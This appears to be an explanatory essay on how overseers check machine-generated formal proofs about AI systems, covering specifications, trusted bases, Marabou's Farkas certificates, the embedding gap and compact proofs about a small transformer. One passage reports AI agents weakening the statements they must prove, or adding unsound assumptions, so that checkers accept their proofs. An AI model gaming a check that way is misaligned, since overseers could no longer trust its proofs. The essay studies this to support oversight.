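# Interfaces for checking machine-generated formal arguments about AI systems

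## What a formal argument about an AI system is, and what people must still check

A formal argument about an AI system is a proof that the system has a stated property, written in a language with fixed rules so that a computer program can check every step. The property might be that a network advising a pilot never gives certain advice in a certain situation, or that a robot stays out of a marked area. Readers of a safety argument in prose have no such program, so they have to check every sentence for gaps themselves.

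AI systems now write many formal proofs, and some are far too long for anyone to read. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's developers ran their checker on it and declared full confidence the next day. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before, so nobody had to ask what the theorem meant. Claims about AI systems rarely have an agreed statement, so someone has to write one and may write the wrong one.

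The overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether an argument justifies relying on an AI system. An interface is whatever the overseer uses to inspect the argument, such as an editor, a report, a diagram or a simulator. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro write that people need not understand the AI system or the proof, only "the specs and the proof verifier", and that the verifier can be a few hundred lines of code. Laying out the parts of a formal argument makes it easier to see how much work understanding "the specs" involves.

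### The parts of a formal argument

The *system model* is the mathematical description of the AI system and its surroundings that the proof is about. For a neural network on its own, the model is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. This is often not enough, because a proof about that function can only relate inputs to outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also ask for a "world model", which describes how the system's outputs affect the world. Proving that no person comes to harm requires a model that connects outputs to harm and a formal definition of harm.

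The *specification* is a precise statement of the property that the system should have. For a neural network f, it usually has the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this form and gives the example of ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five advisories. One of its specifications rules out the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Before a verification tool can check this, someone has to translate "directly ahead and approaching" into numerical intervals, and choosing those intervals requires a judgement about flying.

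The *assumptions* are what the proof takes as given, such as the range of the inputs and the axioms of the logic. The *proof* is a finite chain of steps from the assumptions to the specification. The *proof checker* is a program, ideally a small one, that checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof.

In many cases, a program called a solver searches for a violation of the specification and reports either that it found one or that none exists. It reports a violation as a *counterexample*, a concrete input that breaks the property. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to check a counterexample by running it through the network. An answer that no violation exists gives a person no input to test, so Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a project in which AI agents built checkers for solvers, accepts it only with a *certificate*, data from the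 solver that lets a separate checker confirm the answer. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding the answer. For neural networks, it consists mostly of walking through a tree and adding up linear expressions, as Isac and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

All of this machinery serves *verification*, which means showing that a system model meets its specification. *Validation* means judging whether the specification captures what people actually want. Nagashima (2026) makes the same distinction in *ProofStudio*, a paper on teaching people to use proof software. A checker can accept a formal proof without settling whether the specification is the right one. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, base their distinction on a software engineering standard and describe validation as inherently human work. They also quote the safety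 researcher Nancy Leveson, who traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements rather than errors in carrying them out. If she is right, verification addresses the less common cause of these accidents.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show both activities. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

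ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the most common building block of neural networks after addition and multiplication. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0, so ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) = 0. The specification is that y is never negative.

The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest values that each quantity can take. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU does not change that range. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU raises the lower end to 0, so the second term lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the highest second term from the lowest first term gives 0 − 1, so the best lower bound that interval arithmetic can prove is y ≥ −1.

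That bound is correct but too weak for the specification. For y to reach −1, the first term would have to be 0, which requires a = b = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which requires a = 1 and b = 0. No input meets both conditions, but the method misses this because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this the dependency problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Practical tools reduce it by carrying symbolic expressions through the network instead of just ranges.

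Splitting the inputs into two cases settles the matter:

- Suppose a ≥ b. Then a − b is not negative and ReLU leaves it alone. The sum a + b is not negative either. So y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, and since b ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.
- Suppose a < b. Then a − b is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. So y = a + b, which is at least 0 because both inputs are.

Every pair of inputs falls under one of the cases, so y ≥ 0 for every pair. Written as a certificate, this proof is a tree with two branches, each ending in a sum that a checker can redo. A million random trials would also have found no negative y, but they would have left other inputs untested.

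### What the checker settles here, and what it cannot

A checker that accepts this proof has confirmed that the two cases cover every possibility, that the algebra is right and that each inequality follows from the assumptions. The proof shows that if a and b lie between 0 and 1 and y comes from the formula above, then y is never negative. People must still check whether those conditions hold and whether the conclusion is useful.

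People must first check the input range. Suppose that a and b are sensor readings, and that a change in how the data is prepared lets b fall slightly below zero. At a = 0.5 and b = −0.1 the network computes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this input. The range is harder to get right for real networks, because the inputs that occur in use are only a small part of all possible inputs and, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that part usually has no exact definition. Specifications approximate it, for instance with small regions around known examples. A range can also be too wide. When a yes-or-no input becomes a number between 0 and 1, the tool also has to consider values like 0.97, which mean neither yes nor no.

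People must also check whether "never negative" is the property they wanted. Suppose y is a braking command, a is the closeness of an obstacle according to a camera, and b is its closeness according to radar. Requiring y ≥ 0 sensibly rules out negative braking, but it doesn't ensure that the car brakes when it should. At a = 1 and b = 0, the camera detects an obstacle right in front of the car, the radar detects nothing, and the network outputs 2b = 0, so it does not brake. This satisfies the specification, as would a network that always outputs 0. A checker won't flag either case, because the formal argument doesn't include a requirement to stop in time.

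People must also check that the formula matches the network that actually runs. The proof has no margin for error along the edge b = 0, where y is exactly 0. If the deployed version multiplies a by 1.01 instead of 1 in the second term, y drops to −0.01 at a = 1, b = 0, and the property fails. Rounding happens to be harmless here, because a + b is never smaller than a − b and rounding does not reverse the order of two numbers. It can matter in larger networks, because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In one standard number format, with rounding downwards and working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues tested eight verification tools on networks they had built to exploit such differences, and none of the tools covered everything the deployed networks could do. This shows that a correct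 proof about the formula can coexist with arbitrary behaviour in the running program, though a test on malicious networks doesn't measure how often ordinary ones go wrong.

Modelling the system's surroundings adds more uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

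### The trusted base, and why it shifts

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the axioms, the definitions, the specification and the system model. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, reduce it to four conditions that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs. The underlying theory must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. The definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. Checking the specifications and the checker is therefore not enough, because someone must also compare the model with the deployed system.

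Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its own kernel, the small core that checks proofs, that could let a false theorem pass. There are good remedies for this kind of fault, such as a second checker written by other programmers. But other parts of the trusted base can be faulty even when the checker works correctly. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a file whose only contradiction was in a withdrawn part, it reported that no solution existed and supplied a proof. The project's checker was right to accept the proof, which was valid but for a different problem from the one in the file. The blogger kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, found a similar pattern in lean-zip, a compression program with Lean proofs. One fault was in the code that reads file headers, which had no proofs, and another was in the software that runs Lean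 programs, whose correctness the proofs depend on.

When AI systems write the proofs, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme. This is partly because the author of a proof does not need to be trusted. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In Philipp's project, agents wrote more than 130,000 lines of proofs and code that no person reviewed. People still had to trust a proof kernel, some compilers, the programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict, a few other tools, and the specifications. Philipp considers the specifications the most important item and the one that no tool can check.

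A person who spends weeks on a proof has many chances to notice that the statement is odd, whereas an AI agent under pressure to get a proof accepted has an incentive to change the statement. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports from its case studies that agents tended to weaken what they had to prove, or to add unsound assumptions, when that got the proof accepted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, mentions a project in which the checker accepted 34 of 71 proofs because of a shortcut in a definition. It also cites an audit of Lean test problems that found statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met. A single slip could cause this in the two-input network. If the range of a became "at least 1 and at most 0", no input would qualify, and a checker would accept a proof that y ≥ 0, that y ≥ 5, or that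 y is negative.

So people need to review the statement carefully rather than the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that they should test specifications as well as read them. Writing the statement also takes skill. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses "intent gap" to mean the difference between what a user asks for in ordinary language and what a program precisely does, and argues that AI-written code has widened this gap enormously.

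### What an interface can show

An overseer can look at the statement, at the proof trace, or at example behaviour.

The statement consists of the specification and its assumptions and definitions. For the small network, it fits on one line, where a reader can see and question the range and the property. Statements used in practice can be as unreadable as proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues consider robustness, the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Robustness can be written in one line of mathematics, but specifying it for a set of small images takes a couple of thousand lines in the standard query language for network verifiers. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one response, in which an AI agent must deliver, along with the program and proof, a simpler formal restatement of the specification in a reduced vocabulary,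 so that a reader can tell what the agent proved.

The *proof trace* is the record of the steps the proof takes to reach its conclusion. In a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean or Rocq in which people write and check proofs, the user can stop at any step and see the *goal state*, which consists of the facts available at that point and the claim still to be proved. Reading a trace to catch wrong steps duplicates the checker's work, but it can still show which assumptions the proof uses. The proof for the two-input network never uses the upper limit of 1, so the property holds for all non-negative inputs, however large. It does use b ≥ 0, in both cases, and an overseer who sees this knows which sensor to ask about.

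Example behaviour means concrete inputs with the outputs that follow, or whole runs of a system that the specification allows. A person who would miss the problem in "y ≥ 0" may see it at once in a car that does not brake when there is an obstacle in front of its camera. Hurley and colleagues point out that one behaviour that satisfies the specification but violates the user's intent is enough to show that the specification is invalid. No number of acceptable examples can show that it is valid, because an example no one has checked may still violate that intent.

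## Certificates produced by neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers produce proof traces made up almost entirely of numbers, which a program can check by multiplying and adding. Of the neural network verifiers that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Marabou outputs such certificates.

### How Marabou proves a property

To prove that the network y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) never outputs a negative y when a and b are between 0 and 1, Marabou would look for values of a and b in that range that make y negative.

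Most of the search involves only linear constraints, in which variables are multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. The input ranges are linear, and so is the weighted sum that each neuron computes. The simplex algorithm decides whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. A ReLU is linear on either side of 0, but it is not linear overall because it bends at 0.

Marabou starts by ignoring the link between each ReLU's input and output, and runs simplex on the remaining linear constraints. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the full problem, and the property holds. If simplex finds a solution that satisfies every ReLU, Marabou reports a counterexample. Otherwise it picks one ReLU and splits the problem into two copies, adding "input ≥ 0 and output = input" to one and "input ≤ 0 and output = 0" to the other. It then repeats the process on each copy. The splits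 form a tree whose leaves are the copies that Marabou did not split further. The property holds if the linear constraints at every leaf have no solution.

In the worst case, the number of leaves doubles with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ leaves. Verifiers avoid most splits by first narrowing the range of each quantity. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. If its input cannot be negative, the verifier does not need to split on that ReLU.

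### Farkas' lemma

At each leaf, Marabou has to justify its conclusion that some linear constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, provides a way to do this. Write every equation as p(x) = 0 and every inequality as q(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for all the variables and p and q are linear expressions. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a version equivalent to this one:

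The constraints p₁(x) = 0, …, pₖ(x) = 0 and q₁(x) ≥ 0, …, qₘ(x) ≥ 0 have no solution if and only if there are numbers c₁, …, cₖ of any sign, and non-negative numbers d₁, …, dₘ, for which the sum

c₁p₁(x) + … + cₖpₖ(x) + d₁q₁(x) + … + dₘqₘ(x)

is a negative constant.

These multipliers are the certificate for the leaf. If some x satisfied all the constraints, every term with a p would be 0 and every term with a q would be a product of two non-negative numbers, so the sum would be at least 0. But the sum is a negative constant, so no such x exists. The d's must be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

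A program checks the multipliers by confirming that all the variables cancel and a negative number remains. This check relies only on the easy half of the lemma, proved in the previous paragraph. The harder half guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, so a verifier that correctly reports that there is no solution can always supply a certificate.

If a strict inequality such as y < 0 has a positive multiplier, any solution would make the sum greater than 0, so a sum of exactly 0 is already a contradiction.

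### The certificate for the two-input network

Interval arithmetic shows that a + b is never negative, so the first ReLU needs no split. The certificate can record this as a lemma with multiplier 1 for a ≥ 0 and 1 for b ≥ 0, which add up to a + b ≥ 0. The input of the second ReLU, a − b, can have either sign, so the verifier splits there, into the same two cases as before: y = 2b where a ≥ b, and y = a + b where a ≤ b. Each case is a leaf, with these multipliers:

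| Constraint | Multiplier where a ≥ b | Multiplier where a ≤ b |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b ≥ 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 − a ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − b ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the condition that defines the case | 0 | 0 |
| −y > 0 (the assumption y < 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the network's equation | 1, for y − 2b = 0 | 1, for y − a − b = 0 |

In the leaf where a ≥ b, the sum is 2b − y + (y − 2b), which is 0. In the leaf where a ≤ b, it is a + b − y + (y − a − b), which is also 0. A solution in either leaf would make that leaf's sum greater than 0, because −y > 0 is strict and has multiplier 1. Neither leaf therefore has a solution, so y is never negative.

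Marabou stores less than this, keeping only the multipliers for the equations. The checker works out the rest from the range of each variable. In the case where a ≥ b, the stored multipliers produce the equation y − 2b = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take, which is the upper limit of y minus twice the lower limit of b. If that value is negative, the left side can never be 0.

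These ranges include their end points, so y < 0 has to be replaced with something like y ≤ −0.001, and the certificate then proves only that y > −0.001. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) makes the same kind of replacement in a worked example, but also describes a certificate that avoids it by using multipliers that combine the constraints into the desired inequality. For instance, where a ≥ b, adding twice the constraint b ≥ 0 to the equation y = 2b gives y ≥ 0. An overseer who needs the exact property should check which version the tool proved.

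### Why verifiers need checkers, and what the checkers cover

Marabou is a complex library that runs on several platforms, and Desmartin and colleagues consider a direct proof of its correctness close to infeasible. It also uses floating-point numbers, and the simplex algorithm combines the same equations repeatedly, so small rounding errors can grow. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that researchers had found multiple errors in verification tools by 2022.

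That paper added certificates to Marabou, and a first checker for them. The checker recomputes the sum at every leaf and confirms that every split covers both sides of a ReLU in the problem. Some of the range-narrowing steps depend on the bend in a ReLU, so multipliers cannot justify them. For each of these steps, the certificate names a rule, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, which is part of the trusted base.

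The researchers tried this on 45 ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou reported no violation for 113 of the 180 combinations. The certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 certificates, and the other 97 certificates passed. The researchers then gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts had been right even where its certificates were wrong, so a rejected certificate is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

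Producing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, but the researchers had switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and its preprocessing ran before proof production began. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described proof production as compatible with only some of Marabou's features.

The first checker is part of Marabou and also uses floating-point numbers, so it can make its own rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, an industrial programming language and prover with exact arithmetic. Imandra can run a program and prove theorems about the same code, so the checker that runs is the same one the proofs are about. They proved the easy half of Farkas' lemma in Imandra and showed that it applies to the linear constraints in Marabou's problems. The complete checker must also handle splits and range-narrowing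 rules correctly. They proved several properties of this kind but left a full proof to future work. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic limits performance.

Even a perfect checker would leave two gaps. The Imandra program receives the equations and ranges that Marabou worked with, so it would not detect an earlier error in translating the network into equations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* acknowledges that verifiers assume a network that never rounds, so exact arithmetic in the checker does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

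Gokavarapu's design represents every multiplier as a fraction. A checker tests that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the remaining constant is negative. Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities with non-zero multipliers. The two-input network has three variables once its equations are simplified, so four inequalities are enough. The leaf where a ≤ b uses exactly four, counting half of the equation as one inequality. The bound limits the size of each leaf but not the number of leaves. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes how to join the leaf certificates into one tree and reuse lemmas between branches. It also outlines planned experiments on standard benchmarks.

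### Making certificates smaller

During its search, Marabou saves many lemmas that the finished proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents a method that starts from the contradiction at each leaf, traces which lemmas it depends on, and deletes the others. The method then looks for lemmas that a leaf uses but can do without. If the sum at a leaf is −2 and one lemma contributes −1 of that, the sum without the lemma is −1, which is still negative, so that leaf doesn't need the lemma.

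The evaluation used six benchmarks. The table gives averages over the problems that every variant of the method solved. Certificate size is measured in proof vectors, which are the lists of multipliers for single leaves or lemmas. The "after" columns are for the best-performing algorithm.

| Benchmark | ReLUs or similar units per network | Proof vectors before | Proof vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
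|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Wine classification | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |

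On average, certificates were 37–82 per cent smaller and took 30–88 per cent less time to check, though verification took 7–20 per cent longer on most benchmarks. Smaller certificates also let Marabou finish more proofs. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems and proved 82 properties. Deleting unused lemmas, without the search for slack, prevented every memory failure and raised the number of proofs to 107.

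The largest network in the table is a fair guide to what Marabou can handle when it produces certificates, because the evaluation included every benchmark from the field's annual competition on which this mode scales reasonably well. With minimisation, 69 of the 189 problems about the digit network still ran out of time after five hours each. That network has 1,750 ReLUs and roughly 570,000 weights, while large language models have billions of weights. Verifiers that produce no certificates can use optimisations that proof production rules out, so these figures are not an upper limit for verification in general.

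*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network instead of the original. The method merges neurons whose outputs have similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer that covers the resulting error. For each input, the smaller network therefore produces a range of outputs that always includes the original network's output. The full certificate combines a proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that its ranges include the original outputs. If the smaller network violates the property, the counterexample may be a side effect of merging, in which case the method undoes some of the merging and tries again. The researchers expect much smaller certificates, but the paper describes work in progress, and they had not yet implemented or measured the method.

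### What an overseer can learn from a certificate

Even the smallest certificates in the table are too long to read. The robot navigation network has two layers of 16 ReLUs and three outputs. Marabou's encoding has one equation for each of the 35 neurons and one for each of the 32 ReLUs, so a proof vector has 67 entries if the verifier keeps all the equations. An average certificate of 8,027 vectors would then hold more than half a million numbers, although many may be zero.

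The checkers return only a verdict, which is "true" or "false" for the Imandra checker and "accept" or "reject" for Gokavarapu's. The papers include proof trees for human readers, but only for toy networks with a handful of neurons. An overseer who sees only the verdict learns whether the proof is valid, which is valuable, but not how the proof works.

A program could also use the same data to list the input limits that have a non-zero multiplier anywhere in the tree, or the leaves where the contradiction has little slack. In the two-input network, both sums are exactly 0, so there is no slack. This fits the earlier finding that a one per cent change in a single weight can break the property.

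Such a summary can mislead, however, because a certificate lists what one proof used, and another proof may need less. The certificate for the two-input network uses a ≥ 0, both in the lemma and at one of the leaves. Yet y ≥ 0 holds for every a, including negative values, because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and a + b is at least as large as a − b whenever b ≥ 0. An overseer reading the summary might wrongly conclude that a negative reading from the camera, which supplies a, would invalidate the guarantee. Minimisation does not solve this, because it removes lemmas but keeps the multipliers that the verifier found.

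Unlike the table of multipliers, the two-line argument about a + b and a − b also explains why the property holds. The argument comes from looking at how the network is built, whereas a verifier that splits cases and solves linear constraints can check the property without looking for such a pattern.

### From input numbers to the world

Every constraint in a certificate is about numbers that enter or leave the network, whereas an overseer cares about aircraft, cars and people. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two the "embedding gap". They divide a full safety proof into three steps:

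1. The network has a property that concerns only its input and output numbers.
2. Given how the surrounding software converts measurements into those numbers and back, the network then has a property stated in real quantities.
3. Given how the rest of the system behaves, the whole system is then safe.

Marabou and its certificates cover the first step. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) illustrates the other steps with a car that follows another car and uses a network to control its acceleration. The car in front drives at a constant speed. If the gap between them is larger than v²/(2B), where v is the speed at which the gap is closing and B is a fixed braking strength, the network must brake with at least strength B. The laws of motion then guarantee that the cars do not collide. If v is 20 metres per second and B is 8 metres per second squared, the required gap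 is 25 metres.

The software scales each measurement to a number between −1 and 1 before passing it to the network. Suppose the specification uses a scale from 0 to 100 metres, so that 25 metres becomes −0.5, while the software in the car uses a scale from 0 to 200 metres. A gap of 30 metres then reaches the network as −0.7, which stands for 15 metres in the specification. Since 15 is less than 25, the specification does not require the network to brake. The proof therefore does not cover a gap of 30 metres, although the specification's author believes it does. Marabou would produce the same certificate whichever scale the car used, and every checker would accept it.

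VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing properties, makes such mistakes hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it has no formally defined meaning, and that its queries can only check whether a violation exists, so users have to negate statements about all inputs by hand.

Vehicle is a specification language that addresses these problems. Users write the property in real quantities, state how these correspond to the network's numbers, and can use phrases such as "for every image". Vehicle then generates the low-level queries for Marabou. It also passes the result to Agda, a proof assistant, where people can prove properties of the program around the network. In the car example, an overseer could read a condition in metres next to the formula that converts it, instead of a bare −0.5. Of the eight tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compared, only Vehicle deals with the embedding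 gap.

Someone still has to compare the conversion in the specification with the one in the car. Vehicle also covers only part of the argument so far. According to Komendantskaya, in 2025 it worked only with the verifier Marabou and the proof assistant Agda. The car example also needs a tool that can reason about continuous motion, such as the prover KeYmaera X. Komendantskaya wants languages like Vehicle to include certified checkers, so that users don't have to take the verifier's answer on trust.

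Distance and speed are convenient examples because a simple formula turns them into input numbers. For a network that reads camera images, a specification would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian on the road, and no one has a formula for that.

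## Short proofs about a small transformer

The two-line argument about the two-input network was shorter than the certificate because it used the way the network is built. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out, to shorten proofs of the transformer's accuracy. Research on "compact proofs" starts with this experiment, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS on 12 December 2024.

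### The task and the theorem

The transformer reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. In the main experiment K is 4. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of all possible sequences. On average the models gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

The theorem for each model is that its accuracy, averaged over all possible sequences, is at least some number b. This guarantee is weaker than the properties Marabou checks, because it allows the model to fail on some sequences and does not identify them.

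Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that the program's result is a valid lower bound whatever the weights are. The researchers wrote the argument on paper. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that it could also be done in a proof assistant. Until someone does that, the argument is part of the trusted base. So is the assumption that rounding makes no difference, which the researchers left to future work. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the full proof includes a record of them all.

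### Running every input

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence and counts the right answers. With four numbers there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. The researchers estimate that this takes 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, operations, and Gross says it runs in a minute or a minute and a half. The bound is exact, and the proof requires no knowledge of how the model works.

Each extra number multiplies the count of possible sequences by 64. With 20 numbers there are 64²⁰ sequences, about 10³⁶, and running the model on all of them would take an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations. That is about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Running only half of the sequences and counting the rest as wrong would halve the computation, but it would also cut the guaranteed accuracy to about 50 per cent.

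### How the model finds the largest number

The model has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the sequence counts. The head scores each number and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each number adds points to the 64 possible answers, in proportion to its weight. The last number in the sequence also adds some points directly. The model outputs the answer with the most points.

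The researchers found that larger numbers get higher scores and that most of a number's points go to that same number. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next number down. In the sequence 41, 40, 40, 40, the 41 gets about 53 per cent of the weight, and the three 40s share the rest. The second pattern is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly matters because only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the sequence and the direct points from the last number have very little effect.

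### Proofs that use this account

In the sequence 12, 50, 30, 20, the right answer is 50. The model gets it right if it gives 50 a higher score than every wrong answer. For any wrong answer, the difference between its score and the score for 50 has the same sign as a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Ignoring the small effects of order, each term depends only on its own number and the last number in the sequence. If the term for 30 is at least as favourable to the wrong answer as the term for 12, replacing the 12 with another 30 cannot hurt the wrong answer. So if the model is right about 30, 50, 30, 20, this wrong answer does not win in the original sequence either. If the term for 12 is more favourable, the same argument works with 12, 50, 12, 20.

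The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, however long the sequence is. The researchers call this the cubic proof. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. This figure understates the model's accuracy because the program counts a sequence as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions fails, even if the model gets the original right.

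Even shorter proofs have to avoid going through every combination of three values. They rely on the finding that attention gives little weight to a number well below the largest, so the program can treat all such numbers together and assume the worst case for them. This reduces the computation to about 2 million operations and lowers the guarantee to 70.2 per cent.

Even that figure requires a way around the dependency problem, which also weakened interval arithmetic. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f + g, where both f and g depend on y. If g depends almost entirely on y, the program can add the average of g for each y to f before minimising, which loosens the bound much less than minimising f and g separately. Without this trick, the guarantee is 34.9 per cent for about the same amount of computation.

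The program can also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so one row of 64 values describes the table almost completely.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
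| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models, and the researchers rounded the other figures to powers of two. They tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. They also trained models on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For these, the cubic proof guaranteed 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent respectively in under two minutes, whereas brute force is infeasible for 20 numbers.

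Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. An overseer would have little use for a proof that a model is right at least 70 per cent of the time if it is actually right 99.9 per cent of the time. Average accuracy may also be the wrong property to prove if a few failures matter much more than the rest. Gross told Filan that the property is easy to change, because the proofs already split the inputs into cases and can give more weight to the dangerous ones, though the bounds may get much worse.

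### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide understanding of the model. They measure understanding by "unexplained dimensionality", the number of values the program must still work out case by case, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force treats the model as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the tables for the model's separate parts, which contain about 2¹⁴ values. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter.

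I would expect some of this correlation from the definitions alone

Both quantities grow with the number of cases the program has to work through. The experiment also did not test human readers. The researchers understood the model before they wrote the short proofs, so the proofs record understanding that people already had. As evidence that proofs also provide understanding, the researchers point out that averaging the last number's direct points over all its possible values barely changes the bound, which shows that those points hardly depend on what the last number is. But they also write that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Showing that a reader learns from a short proof would take a different experiment, such as one where people read proofs of different lengths and then predict where the model fails.

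Readers also have to consider a proof's length together with its bound. Across all 102 strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the model tend to give weaker bounds, because their shorter descriptions leave more out. Among proofs of the same type, however, a more accurate description tends to give a stronger bound. For example, proofs that reduce the attention table to a single row tend to give stronger bounds for models whose tables are close to that form.

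Proof length is more convincing as a way to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on an algebra task, for which earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations. The paper turns these and a new explanation into proofs, and the new one gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way to measure explanations. One use he has in mind is grading explanations written by AI systems. A plausible description of a neuron is easy to write but hard to check, whereas a program can measure a proof's length and bound.

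### Structureless errors

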